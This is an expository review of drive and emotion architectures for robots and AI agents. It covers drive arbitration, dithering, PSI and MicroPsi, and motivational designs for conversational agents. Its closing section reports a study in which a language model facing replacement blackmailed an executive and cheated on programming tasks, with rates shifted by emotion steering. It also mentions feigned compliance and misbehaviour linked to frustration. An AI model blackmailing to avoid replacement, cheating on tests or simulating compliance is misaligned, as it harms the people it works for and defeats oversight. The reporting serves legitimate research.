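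Gros (2009), in *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems*, proposes rewarding the agent when its anger subsides, because people are usually content once they have dealt with what made them angry. Gros acknowledges that there is no direct clinical evidence for this as a general rule. The reward is also the same however the agent calms down, so a robot could earn it by finding another route, breaking the door or pushing the person aside. Each emotion in Gros's scheme also has a preferred level, and the agent gets a learning signal when the emotion occurs too rarely or too often. A designer would presumably want that level to be zero for anger.

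Frustration may not need its own mechanism. In *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, Hilpert and Szűcs (2026) simulated agents pursuing goals in dice and corridor tasks. The agents' simulated mood rose as success approached and fell sharply when they failed. Both patterns came from the distance to the goal and the agent's expectations about its actions, without a separate module for either. These models differ on whether frustration is a drive or a by-product of pursuing goals, so RAGE, like social PLAY, has no accepted formal model.

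Few designers want to build in rage, since it would make a robot push back against restraint, but something like it can appear in systems not designed to have it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that a language model expressed more frustration each time its answers were rejected, and almost none after a neutral turn. The study also measured frustration with a probe, a simple detector that reads a quantity from a model's internal activity. When the probe's reading just before a reply was one standard deviation higher, the odds of misbehaviour were about 31 per cent higher, enough to raise a 10 per cent chance to about 13 per cent.

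This link is modest and may not be causal. The frustration a judge saw in the model's words didn't predict misbehaviour, and the probe's readings barely changed on puzzles where the judge saw much frustration. Rejection also didn't make the model worse at correcting arithmetic, a separate task.

The same experiments suggest that removing frustration can damage a model's ability to correct mistakes. The researchers trained the model on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, narrated calmly, and on 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a planted error. It then showed less frustration when its answers were rejected, but whether it could still correct mistakes depended on the error-fixing examples. Two other interventions lowered frustration just as much but damaged that ability.

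## Choosing one action when drives compete

A robot can have several urges at once, but it often has to choose a single action. Suppose the household robot is playing with a child when it hears an unexplained noise in the next room. On a scale from 0 to 1, its urges are 0.5 for seeking, 0.3 for play, 0.6 for care and 0.7 for fear. It can inspect the noise, stay and play with the child, or retreat alone. These invented numbers show how well each action would serve each drive, with a minus sign where the action works against it:

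| Action | Seeking | Play | Care | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the noise | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Stay and play with the child | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Retreat alone | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Arbitration turns these numbers into one action. The robot's choice depends on whether its designers use a weighted sum, give control to the strongest drive, let separate learners bid for control, or add vetoes.

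### Sums, winners, bids and vetoes

A weighted sum multiplies each effect by the current urge and adds up the results. If $u_i$ is the urge from drive $i$ and $e_i(a)$ is the effect of action $a$ on that drive, then

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i u_i\, e_i(a)$$

- Inspecting scores 0.45 + 0 + 0.12 − 0.35 = 0.22.
- Staying scores 0.10 + 0.27 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.61.
- Retreating scores 0 + 0 − 0.18 + 0.63 = 0.45.

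The robot stays and plays because seeking, play and care together outweigh fear, its strongest single urge. Retreating scores $0.9f - 0.18$, where $f$ is the level of fear, so it beats staying, which scores 0.61, once $f$ rises above about 0.88. A weighted sum works much like a utility function, except that its weights change with the robot's condition.

If the strongest drive takes control, only fear counts, and the robot retreats. It would retreat even if leaving the child scored far below −0.3 for care. If fear fell below 0.6, care would be strongest and the robot would stay. The two rules therefore disagree whenever fear is between 0.6 and 0.88. Control by the strongest drive is easy to program and explain, but it can't find a compromise that suits several drives moderately well.

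A separate learner for each drive predicts how well each action will serve that drive in the long run, and its predictions are used as bids. If each bid in this example equals urge times effect, adding the bids for each action gives the weighted sum again, and the robot plays. If the highest single bid wins instead, the robot retreats, because fear's bid for retreating is 0.63 and no other bid is above 0.45. The bigger difference is that each learner's predictions can change separately with experience. If noises from that room turn out to be harmless, the fear learner may lower its bid without any change to the other learners' predictions.

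A veto rules out an action however strongly other drives favour it. Suppose the designer forbids any action whose effect on care is below −0.2. The robot can then no longer retreat alone, so even when fear is in control it stays, because staying satisfies fear better than inspecting does. The veto stops a nervous robot from leaving the child alone, but in a fire it would keep the robot in the room unless its list of possible actions included leaving with the child.

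### Early robots and characters

In 1997 Lola Cañamero described simulated creatures whose motivations, such as hunger, thirst and curiosity, competed until the most active one took control. Moerland and colleagues credit this work with helping to interest computer scientists in emotion as part of decision-making. Around the same time, Juan Velásquez developed Cathexis, a model with six basic emotions, and used it in a robot pet called Yuppy. The model later became a basis for Kismet, Cynthia Breazeal's robotic head. Kismet had drives for company, for stimulation from toys and for rest. Each drive had a comfortable range, and either too much or too little attention could push a drive outside it.

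Architectures like Cathexis could handle various tasks, but Moerland and colleagues note that they were limited in how well they could learn from exploration and feedback. George Konidaris and Andrew Barto moved closer to reinforcement learning in *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (2006). They put a robot's drives on comparable scales and let the robot adjust the drives' priorities during its lifetime.

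### One learner for all needs or one for each

A learning agent can have a single learner for all its needs or a separate learner for each. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs in a simulated grid world. The agent had four needs, and the resource for each was concentrated in a different corner. Each need had a level that started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. The levels fell by 0.004 per step, so a level at its set point would reach zero in 1,250 steps. The resources never ran out, but while the agent stayed at one, the levels of its other three needs kept falling.

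The agent could see its own levels and the three-by-three patch of cells around it. It had 30,000 steps to learn, with no restarts. In one design, a single deep Q-network (DQN) received a reward for reducing the combined drive. In the other, each of the four needs had its own DQN and its own reward. At each step, the program added up the four networks' values for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Each design had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, so neither had an advantage in size. The team chose the discount factor, 0.5, that worked best for the single network.

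A DQN agent usually starts by acting at random and gradually relies more on what it has learned. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this exploration period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner did better with longer exploration, while the separate learners did about equally well at every length. With only one step of exploration, the separate learners matched or beat the best single learner.

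According to the team, a move that serves one need also exposes the learners for the other needs to places they wouldn't have selected. When hunger determines the move, for example, the thirst learner gets data about the area near the food. The agent therefore explores as a side effect of its competing needs, without a curiosity reward or long periods of random movement.

In a second test, halfway through training, the team froze one of the four levels at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. Over 50 runs of each design, the single learner became much worse at maintaining its other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the separate learners kept them stable. All four networks received the frozen value as input, so the separate learners' success can't be explained by the change being hidden from them.

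The reward formula may account for part of this difference. The team used Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula with $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, so a large deviation in one need reduces the reward for relieving another. Correcting a deviation of 1 earns a reward of 1 if the other needs are at their set points. If another level is stuck 15 above its set point, the same correction earns

$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

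The separate learner for that need would still receive a reward of 1. If the frozen level stayed in the formula, the single learner had almost no reward left to learn from. The sum of squares doesn't have this effect, so a fairer test of the architecture would use it for both designs.

The team's journal article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Separate learners again explored without being made to, coped better with changing environments, and remained good at meeting their needs as the number of needs grew. After further analysis, the team attributed the last two advantages to the extra exploration and to more efficient representation, since each network only has to learn what matters for one need.

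The needs in the 2022 experiment were independent, because each resource affected only one level. Yoshida and colleagues point out that bodily needs often interact. During an infection, a fever raises body temperature above its usual value but helps to clear the infection, which reduces the total deviation over time. A single learner can discover this trade-off directly. A learner responsible only for temperature would bid against the fever, and the fever would happen only if other learners outbid that learner.

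Adding up separate bids can also fail because a standard DQN learner predicts future rewards as if it will choose every later action itself. Suppose the robot is in a hallway with doors to three rooms, each of which would satisfy a different need with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot waits one step, each learner predicts entering its own room next, so the bids for waiting total 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the robot enters a room now, that room's learner gets 1. The other two predict reaching their rooms two steps later, after a return to the hallway, so the total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62. The robot therefore waits, and it will keep waiting as long as its needs stay the same. Dulberg and colleagues' agents learned this way and still did well, so the weakness isn't always serious. The team also suggested replacing the simple sum with another learner that adjusts the weight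 of each need as conditions change.

### Giving priority to one need at a time

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, describe an agent that concentrates on one need but doesn't ignore the others. It has three needs and lives in a simulated world, and its designers argue that a system of this kind may have feelings. At each moment it works in three stages:

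1. It estimates its needs and the opportunities around it, and gives priority to the need that most increases its confidence that it will survive.
2. It chooses a plan for meeting that need and adjusts the plan as results differ from what it expected. It handles the other needs with fixed routines.
3. It keeps checking whether another need should take priority.

The choice between competing drives depends on opportunity as well as urgency. Solms and colleagues give the example of a lecturer whose bladder fills during a long talk but who feels the need to urinate only at the end, when relief is possible. If the need becomes acute, it interrupts the lecture anyway. A lecturer who always acted on the strongest drive would leave the room as soon as the need to urinate became the strongest, even with a minute of the talk left.

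Solms and colleagues object to treating needs as interchangeable amounts. An animal in a burning building might be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If only the total mattered, the animal could lower it by avoiding the flames, but still suffocate. This is a good argument against adding up raw deficits. It is weaker against adding up squared deficits, which gives larger deficits extra weight. Squaring still doesn't guarantee survival, because it puts no hard limit on any deficit.

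Solms and colleagues' own agent also uses a single number, expected free energy, to choose among plans. Roughly, this measures how far a plan is likely to leave the agent from its preferred states and how uncertain the agent will remain. They say their number differs because it is computed from a model that keeps the needs distinct and ensures that the agent meets each one. Both sides therefore accept that the agent needs a final score, but they disagree about what goes into it.

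The agent might also put the wrong need first. Solms and colleagues predict that it would return to a place where certain signals used to mean that a need was about to be met, even after those signals had become misleading. While there, it would prioritize that need and neglect the others until they grew too strong to ignore.

### Dithering, lock-in and starvation

An agent can make a good choice at each moment and still not behave sensibly over an hour. It dithers if it keeps switching tasks before finishing any of them. Lock-in is the opposite problem, in which one drive controls behaviour for too long. Starvation occurs when a weak drive never controls behaviour at all.

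The household robot would dither if its fear hovered around 0.88. At 0.87, retreating scores 0.603 and the robot stays with the child, but at 0.89, retreating scores 0.621 and the robot leaves. Small changes in a microphone reading could send it back and forth through the doorway without playing or getting away.

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) catalogues cases of "machine neurosis", behaviour that follows the machine's own logic but looks counterproductive to an outside observer. In one example, a robot chooses between a short, risky route and a long, safe one. A brief sign of danger raises the weight it gives to risk, and that weight then fades, so the robot repeatedly changes route even though the map stays the same. Howard attributes most such failures to near-ties between plans, frequent replanning without commitment, and limited visibility or drifting weights.

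A robot can dither even without noise or drift. Suppose it always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest fear value. It starts in cell A, which has a value of 0.1 and neighbours with values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. It moves to the 0.3 cell, whose other two neighbours both have values of 0.4. A is now the neighbour with the lowest value, so the robot moves back, and it repeats this indefinitely. Forbidding it from returning directly to the cell it just left would break the loop.

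Howard's only reported experiments produced lock-in rather than dithering. A simulated agent searched for food on a 10-by-10 grid that it could see in full. Some of the food was poisonous, and each bad experience added a lasting penalty to the cells involved. In one case, the agent took a 12-move route to food it could have reached in 10. In another, it went to food five moves away instead of food four moves away. The extra distances are small, and avoiding places where it has met poison may be reasonable, but these choices show that a remembered fear can keep shaping an agent's behaviour even when it can see everything around it.

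Designers have several ways to reduce dithering, all of which make the agent less ready to change its mind:

- Persistence commits the agent to its choice for a set number of steps.
- A switching threshold requires a new action to beat the current one by a margin. With a margin of 0.05, the robot would leave the child only when fear rose above about 0.93, and would return only when it fell below about 0.82. Flickering between 0.87 and 0.89 would have no effect.
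- Smoothing averages an urge over time. If each new value counts for a fifth of the average, a one-step jump in fear from 0.7 to 1 raises the average only to 0.76. A lasting jump takes five steps to push it past 0.88.
- Inhibition lets the active drive weaken its rivals. If playing reduces the score of every other action by a tenth, fear has to reach about 0.95 before the robot retreats.

Too much of any remedy causes lock-in. If playing reduced the other scores by a fifth, retreating would score at most 0.58 even with fear at 1, too low to interrupt the game. Howard therefore recommends breaking a commitment when the agent faces a safety risk, finds a much better option or observes something that changes the situation. Howard hasn't tested these remedies on the dithering types, and warns that local fixes can miss larger failures. A series of near-ties might badly delay a robot without any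 one of them setting off a detector. As a check, Howard proposes using an evolutionary algorithm to search for simulated worlds that bring out the robot's worst behaviour.

The original example also contains a case of starvation. If seeking rises from 0.5 to 1 and the other urges stay the same, inspecting the noise scores 0.67 and staying scores 0.71. Seeking is then the strongest urge and at its maximum, but under a weighted sum the robot still doesn't inspect the noise. It would inspect once the urge to play fell to about 0.25, so the problem resolves itself if playing satisfies that urge. If the urge to play never fades, the robot may never investigate anything.

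Berga (2026), in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, uses chance to give weaker goals a turn. Characters in a text-based game world have a ranked list of goals, such as survival, social belonging and exploration, and each goal has conditions that trigger it. The program picks among the triggered goals with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\text{number of triggers met}}{\text{priority rank}}$$

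If survival ranks first with two triggers met and exploration ranks third with one, their shares are 2 and 1/3, so the character explores one time in seven. It then keeps the chosen goal for a set period, from one simulated minute to several days, so that it doesn't switch rapidly between goals.

In a run of 10,000 steps with eight characters, Berga found a balanced spread of goals. This fits the design's purpose, but the run had no comparison, so it doesn't show how much chance or persistence contributed. Choosing by chance also works poorly in an emergency, since a character in danger would ignore survival one time in seven. A household robot could choose by chance between games and cupboards but follow a fixed rule when there is a fire.

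### Who sets the weights

Someone has to decide how much a given level of danger counts against a given level of distress, and the designer usually does this by choosing an importance weight that scales each drive's urge. In the original example, with the same noise and the same child, raising the importance of fear by a little over a quarter makes the robot retreat instead of stay, as does reducing the importance of care by 40 per cent. Removing seeking altogether does not change the choice, because staying would still win by 0.51 to 0.45.

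The estimated effects matter as much as the weights. If the robot estimated that leaving the child alone had no effect on care, instead of −0.3, retreating would score 0.63, slightly more than staying. A designer could choose every weight carefully and still get a robot that abandons the child because it learned a wrong estimate of how leaving affects care.

Changing the weights can also have no effect, as one of Berga's tests shows. Each character scores an action by adding its fit with ten human values, such as power and benevolence, to its compliance with social rules, and subtracting penalties for mismatched beliefs and unfairness. The score is a weighted sum, though its terms are not Panksepp's drives. Berga tried ten proposed actions under five settings, including one that favoured benevolence and one that favoured power. In all 50 runs, the program chose to harvest resources sustainably,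 even when the proposal was to attack an enemy or declare war.

The immediate cause was a tie. Five actions, including sharing resources and waiting idly, had the same top score, and the program chose whichever came first in its list. Berga had specified an expected action for 41 of the runs, and only 11 matched. The scores for two of the proposals suggest a deeper problem:

| Setting | Values score, gathering greedily | Values score, negotiating a pact | Total, gathering greedily | Total, negotiating a pact |
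|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.26 | 1.30 | −0.24 | 3.95 |
| High benevolence | 0.51 | 2.56 | 0.71 | 7.71 |
| High power | 0.58 | 2.92 | −3.09 | −0.03 |
| High belief discrepancy | 0.24 | 1.20 | −26.26 | −22.15 |
| Cooperative utopia | 0.51 | 2.56 | 1.21 | 11.36 |

Greed's values score is about a fifth of the pact's under every setting. Changing a character's values therefore raises or lowers both scores together but never makes greed the better fit, even for a character devoted to power. The weights can change which action fits better only if the actions serve different values, as the robot's three actions serve different drives.

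Berga concludes that the penalty for mismatched beliefs, which reached −26, was far too large compared with the values scores, which never exceeded 2.92. The sizes are badly matched, but in these two cases the penalty was the same for both actions, so it couldn't affect the choice between them. An oversized term distorts the choice when its value differs between actions. If a robot measured fear from 0 to 10 and everything else from 0 to 1, the slightest danger would determine almost every choice. This is why Konidaris and Barto put their robot's drives on comparable scales before adjusting priorities.

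An agent could learn the weights instead, as Dulberg and colleagues suggest, but the learner that adjusts them needs its own measure of success. If that measure is the owner's approval, the robot may learn to give more weight to whatever the owner notices and less to dangers the owner can't see. If it is the robot's total satisfaction, the robot may reduce the weight of any need that is hard to meet. A designer who wants to preserve care has to set a minimum weight for it or prevent the learner from changing its weight, much as Waser proposed for moral emotions.

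In animals, evolution and bodily condition largely determine which drive wins, and not always in a way a designer would want. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that hunger alters social and parental behaviour, including a 2023 experiment in which animals short of energy were less inclined to help others. A household robot that copied this pattern would become less attentive to a crying child as its battery ran down. Its designer could prevent this by reserving enough charge for emergencies, or by making the weight given to care independent of the battery level.

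## Drives that change how an agent thinks

In the examples so far, a drive raises or lowers the scores of the household robot's actions. A drive can also change how the robot perceives, plans and persists. If a child cries on a quiet afternoon, the robot has time to compare several routes and check each for obstacles. If the smoke alarm is ringing as well, it should take the first clear route and ignore everything else. The goal is the same in both cases, but the robot needs different settings for speed, detail and distractibility. Such settings, called modulators, control how an agent pursues the goals determined by its needs.

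### From PSI to MicroPsi and OpenPsi

The idea comes from PSI theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg and published in 1999. It describes the mind as a system that keeps a fixed set of needs close to their targets. *PSI* (2013), an overview of the theory, lists five basic human needs and models thinking, motivation and emotion together. In 2003, Joscha Bach began turning the theory into software called MicroPsi.

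MicroPsi has three groups of needs. Physiological needs include food, water and an undamaged body. The social needs are affiliation, which the agent satisfies through signs of acceptance from others, and "internal legitimacy", which it satisfies by keeping to norms it has absorbed. The cognitive needs are competence, reducing uncertainty, and aesthetics. Survival is not a separate need, because an agent that stays fed and intact survives.

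Dörner's theory also includes four modulators. Arousal is readiness to act. The selection threshold is how much stronger a rival motive must be to displace the current one. The resolution level is how much detail the agent uses in perception and planning, and the securing rate is how often it checks its surroundings. An agent can't think about everything in depth, and these settings limit how widely and deeply it searches.

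*Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) defines an emotion as a combination of modulator settings and pleasure or displeasure, usually directed at something. MicroPsi therefore has no separate module for fear or anger. An anxious agent is uncertain, has low confidence in its own competence, is highly aroused and checks frequently. Anger arises when an obstacle, usually another agent, has blocked an important goal. The selection threshold is then high and the resolution level low, so an angry robot at a jammed door would act quickly, notice little and be hard to distract. Sadness arises when every known route to the goal has failed and there is no obstacle to confront. Arousal then falls and the agent looks for support.

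For Panksepp, by contrast, RAGE and FEAR are dedicated brain circuits. On his account, a designer who wants a robot without rage could leave out the equivalent of the RAGE circuit, whereas on Bach's, something like anger could appear in any agent whose settings reach the right combination.

Needs and modulators partly overlap. Bach's definition of anger includes a shift from the original goal to punishing the obstacle, which changes what the agent pursues. Even an ordinary modulator can determine which need the agent acts on. When the household robot heard a noise while playing with a child, staying scored 0.61 and retreating could score at most 0.72. If the selection threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.15, retreating must score above 0.76, so no amount of fear makes the robot leave. A designer therefore has to test the modulators for safety as carefully as the needs.

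Each need in MicroPsi also has a weight, a gain from satisfaction, a loss from frustration, and a decay, which is how fast the need returns by itself. Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* uses these numbers to describe personalities. An agent whose need for company returns quickly has to keep seeking people out, like an extravert. One whose sense of competence fades fast and drops sharply after each failure is emotionally unstable. When Bach proposed this in 2012, the model ran only in simple simulations with several agents. PSI and its descendants have enough adjustable numbers to fit many patterns of behaviour, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory.

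Cai, Goertzel and colleagues developed OpenPsi, another version of PSI, by formalising part of the theory and borrowing some technical ideas from MicroPsi (*Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*). They then used the model to control a virtual robot in a game (*OpenPsi*).

### Needs for an agent that talks

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) adapt this tradition to agents that act mainly through language. A chatbot doesn't need food, and the most important part of its surroundings is the state of mind of the person it is talking to. They therefore list seven other needs: competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of contact with this particular person), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing, and aesthetic coherence.

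In their view, most chatbots have no explicit motivation, only whatever their prompts and training imply. They want motivation stored as variables that developers can inspect and that last from one conversation to the next. The urge from need $i$ is

$$u_i = \omega_i\, \phi_i(t_i - n_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the target, $n_i$ the current level, $\omega_i$ the importance weight, and $\phi_i$ a curve that turns the gap into pressure. Mikeda and Goertzel call $n_i$ a deficit, but the formula makes sense only if it is a level. They suggest an S-shaped curve, on which small gaps barely matter and large ones matter a great deal. On one such curve, $\phi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-10(x-0.4)})$, a gap of 0.1 gives a pressure of 0.05 and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.73. If the larger gap is in nurturing, a companion with a weight of 0.9 has an urge of 0.66, while a research assistant with a weight of 0.3 has an urge of 0.22.

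Mikeda and Goertzel want the agent to keep each need within a band, so that it doesn't try to "maximize nurturing forever". The S-shaped curve only partly achieves this. The urge falls almost to zero above the target, so the agent loses its reason to comfort someone further but gains no reason to hold back. Keramati and Gutkin's distance formula penalises levels above the target as well as levels below it.

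The program then computes six modulators from the needs and urges:

| Modulator | What it controls | What the program computes it from |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | Positive or negative tone | Balance of pleasant and unpleasant signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Speed and readiness to act | Sum of all urges |
| Dominance | Approach or avoidance | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail or speed | Overall urge minus urgency |
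| Focus | Stability of goals, and confidence required before asserting something | Strength and urgency of the main goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user or to the agent's own reflections | Ratio of needs the agent can meet outwardly to those it can meet inwardly |

The resolution level depends separately on how strong a need is and how soon the agent must act on it. An agent with a strong need therefore thinks carefully when it has no deadline and responds quickly in an emergency.

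### One turn with a distressed student

Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the design with CompanionAgent, which guides people through reflection and meditation. A student opens a session in distress, and the agent goes through ten stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The agent picks out signs of distress and recalls recent sessions. |
| 2. Need estimation | Pressure from nurturing, affinity and competence rises sharply, but legitimacy stays normal. |
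| 3. Modulation | Arousal, resolution level and exteroception become high, dominance and focus moderate, and valence warm. |
| 4. Feeling | The agent labels this combination "concern". |
| 5. Appraisal | It classes the situation as distress and as an opening to talk about feelings. |
| 6. Candidates | It lists possible acts, including empathising, guiding a breathing exercise, asking how strong the feeling is, and staying silent. |
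| 7. Selection | It chooses to empathise and then guide the breathing. |
| 8. Action | It puts the chosen act into words. |
| 9. Evaluation and learning | When the student responds well, it becomes more likely to choose this act in similar situations. |
| 10. Governor | It limits how far its motivational state can move in one cycle. |

Modulation comes before appraisal, so the agent's present state affects how it interprets a message. The agent can therefore interpret the same sentence differently on different occasions, as people do. A state left over from earlier can also distort the interpretation, so an agent that is still guarded might treat a question asked out of fear as a challenge.

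Mikeda and Goertzel use "feeling" only for the label at stage 4, before the agent acts, and "emotion" only for the judgement of the outcome at stage 9. Concern, for example, is a feeling, and something like relief is an emotion. An emotion reflects how much the agent's needs changed compared with how much it expected them to change, so it can guide learning in a way that a feeling can't.

The example isn't fully consistent with the rules. Valence is supposed to reflect the balance of pleasant and unpleasant signals, so it should be negative when three needs have just moved away from their targets. Mikeda and Goertzel give the agent a warm valence instead, without explaining why. Warmth is right for comforting a student, so the rule may need changing.

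At stage 7, a fast process favours whatever serves the most pressing need, and a slow one weighs each act against all the goals. If $\pi_f(a)$ and $\pi_s(a)$ are their preferences for act $a$, the final preference is

$$\pi(a) = \lambda\, \pi_f(a) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_s(a)$$

The share given to the fast process is

$$\lambda = \sigma(k_1 U + k_2 A - k_3 R), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

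where $U$ is urgency, $A$ is arousal, $R$ is the need for careful thought, and the designer chooses the constants $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Suppose all three constants are 1, and the fast process splits its preference 0.6 to 0.4 between empathising alone and empathising followed by breathing, while the slow process splits it 0.3 to 0.7. With urgency at 0.4, arousal at 0.6 and the need for careful thought at 0.9, $\lambda$ is about 0.52. Adding the breathing exercise wins by 0.54 to 0.46. With urgency and arousal at 1 and the need for careful thought at 0.1, $\lambda$ rises to 0.87 and the agent only empathises.

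Mikeda and Goertzel write that a user in crisis can't wait for a long calculation. But a crisis also raises the need for careful thought, which in their design grows with ambiguity and ethical or safety risk. If a student hints at self-harm, urgency raises $\lambda$ and risk lowers it, so the outcome depends on constants that nobody has set yet.

The slow process scores an act by adding up its contribution to every goal. Within a goal, it multiplies the considerations in favour and takes a root, so a weak consideration lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.3 instead of 0.5. It then multiplies the result by one minus the strength of each objection. Mikeda and Goertzel describe this as giving objections the force of a veto, but an objection reduces only the contribution of the goal it belongs to. Suppose three goals have equal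 weight, and challenging the student's beliefs scores 0.9 for nurturing, 0.9 for competence and, because of a total objection, zero for legitimacy. Its total of 1.8 still beats the 1.7 of an act that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The designer would have to attach the objection to every goal to get a real veto.

ResearchAgent, a second example, runs the same ten stages with different weights and behaves differently. Someone asks it to summarise the literature on sleep and memory. Because the request is broad, pressure to reduce uncertainty rises, dominance and focus become high, and the feeling is "engagement". The agent asks a question to narrow the topic before it searches.

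### Keeping small changes small

At stage 10, the design relies on MetaMo, Lian and Goertzel's 2025 mathematical framework for motivation. MetaMo places two overgoals above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours keeping a stable identity and staying within safety limits, and transcendence favours exploration and change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) describes any open-ended intelligence as constantly balancing the two.

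MetaMo also requires the whole cycle to be a contraction, which means that it brings similar states closer together:

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c \cdot d(x, y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are two motivational states, $F$ is one full cycle of appraisal and decision, $d$ is the distance between two states, $c$ is the shrinking factor, and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance. Suppose two copies of CompanionAgent receive the same messages, but one starts with arousal 0.4 higher because of an earlier conversation. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the difference is at most 0.22 after one cycle, 0.13 after two and 0.085 after three, and this upper bound approaches 0.04. If the difference instead grew by 20 per cent per cycle, it would be almost 1 after five cycles, nearly the full width of a scale from 0 to 1.

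The governor tries to achieve stability by moving only part of the way from the current state $x_t$ to the state $x_t^*$ that the rest of the cycle calls for:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, x_t^*$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, arousal of 0.3 and a target of 0.9, the new arousal is 0.42. Individuation lowers $\alpha$ and transcendence raises it. This smoothing doesn't guarantee a contraction, because the target may depend on the current state. If the targets of two states differ by 1.5 times as much as the states do, in the same direction, the gap between the states grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 per cycle. The governor then slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

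Even a true contraction has limited value for safety. It keeps the agent's states close together but doesn't make them good, so an agent could settle reliably into a state that neglects the user. The agent's choice of action can also flip at a threshold. Two copies that differ by 0.04 might fall on opposite sides of the threshold, say different things, receive different replies and develop differently. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they haven't yet connected their scoring rule to MetaMo's stability guarantee.

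MicroPsi and OpenPsi have both run as working programs. Bach's group used MicroPsi for agents in virtual worlds and for robot control, and later connected MicroPsi 2 to the video game *Minecraft*. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a post on a project forum, links to a public repository with MetaMo's code. The conversational design is still a proposal, which Mikeda and Goertzel call an architectural synthesis with partial formalisation. They report no experiments, so the distressed student is only an illustration. They also warn that a system could learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else, so they want every state and action logged.

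### A drive without a reasoner

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes separating drive and reasoning more sharply, by putting them in different components. The drive component, called the id, would decide whether the agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, and a language model, called the ego, would work out how to do it. The names come from psychoanalysis, but the proposal doesn't use its theory. Developers currently make many of the id's decisions by hand when they set schedules, retry limits and stopping rules.

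Shkolnikov tested whether useful control could arise in a component too simple to reason. A controller moved a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. In the versions that used sensors, it had only 20 adjustable numbers. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When it expired, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the same body. The controllers received no reward and couldn't observe how long they had left. Those that kept the body near food lasted longer and had more chances to leave copies. Shkolnikov ran each condition three times, with 2,048 parallel lineages.

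In the first world, a built-in guidance signal already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection settled on a constant backward push that kept the body too slow to turn and held it just inside the feeding area. A hand-built controller that steered by its sensors did better.

In the second world, the guidance signal was out of date, so a constant push no longer worked well. The evolved populations spent 68, 74 and 86 per cent of their time near the food in the three runs. The figure was 41 per cent with the best constant push and 67 per cent with a hand-built sensing controller.

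In the third world, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor after 50 lifetimes. Populations that had stopped mutating steered away from the food and spent less than 1 per cent of their time near it. Populations that could still mutate, and whose mutation size could also change, recovered to above 41 per cent in all three runs. Populations with a fixed mutation size did not recover reliably. Separately, Shkolnikov moved the food to a different source. The populations that could still adapt then spent 80, 54 and 72 per cent of their time near it, compared with 43, 17 and 20 per cent for those that had stopped mutating.

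The experiment shows that selection can produce and revise useful behaviour without giving any controller a goal. It is less clear that the result is a drive. The urges in MicroPsi grow with the deficit, but a controller that can't sense its remaining lifetime can't have an urge that grows as that lifetime runs out. The designer also still chose what prolonged a controller's life and, as the first world shows, that choice can favour behaviour nobody intended.

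Shkolnikov didn't connect the id to a language model, give it tools or test whether it could carry a drive from one task to the next. The proposed safeguards are also untested. They include keeping permissions outside the id, so that the id can influence what the agent attempts but can't expand the agent's authority.

### Emotion-like states in language models

Mikeda, like Goertzel and Shkolnikov, would add motivation to language models from outside. Recent evidence suggests that the models already contain something emotion-like. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts, such as curiosity, frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team extracted each representation from 1,000 generated stories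 about the emotion, and that the representations responded to how dangerous a described situation was.

The team then steered the model, which means strengthening or weakening a representation while the model runs. In one fictional test described by IT Brief New Zealand, the model read company emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that one of the executives responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The representations also affected which of two activities the model preferred and how often it cheated on programming tasks. The blackmail test used an early snapshot of the model that Anthropic never released, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

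Steering changed the representation, and the behaviour changed in response. This is stronger evidence than the frustration probe in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, whose readings were only shown to be correlated with misbehaviour. In related work described in *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, Wang and colleagues traced emotional expression to particular components inside language models.

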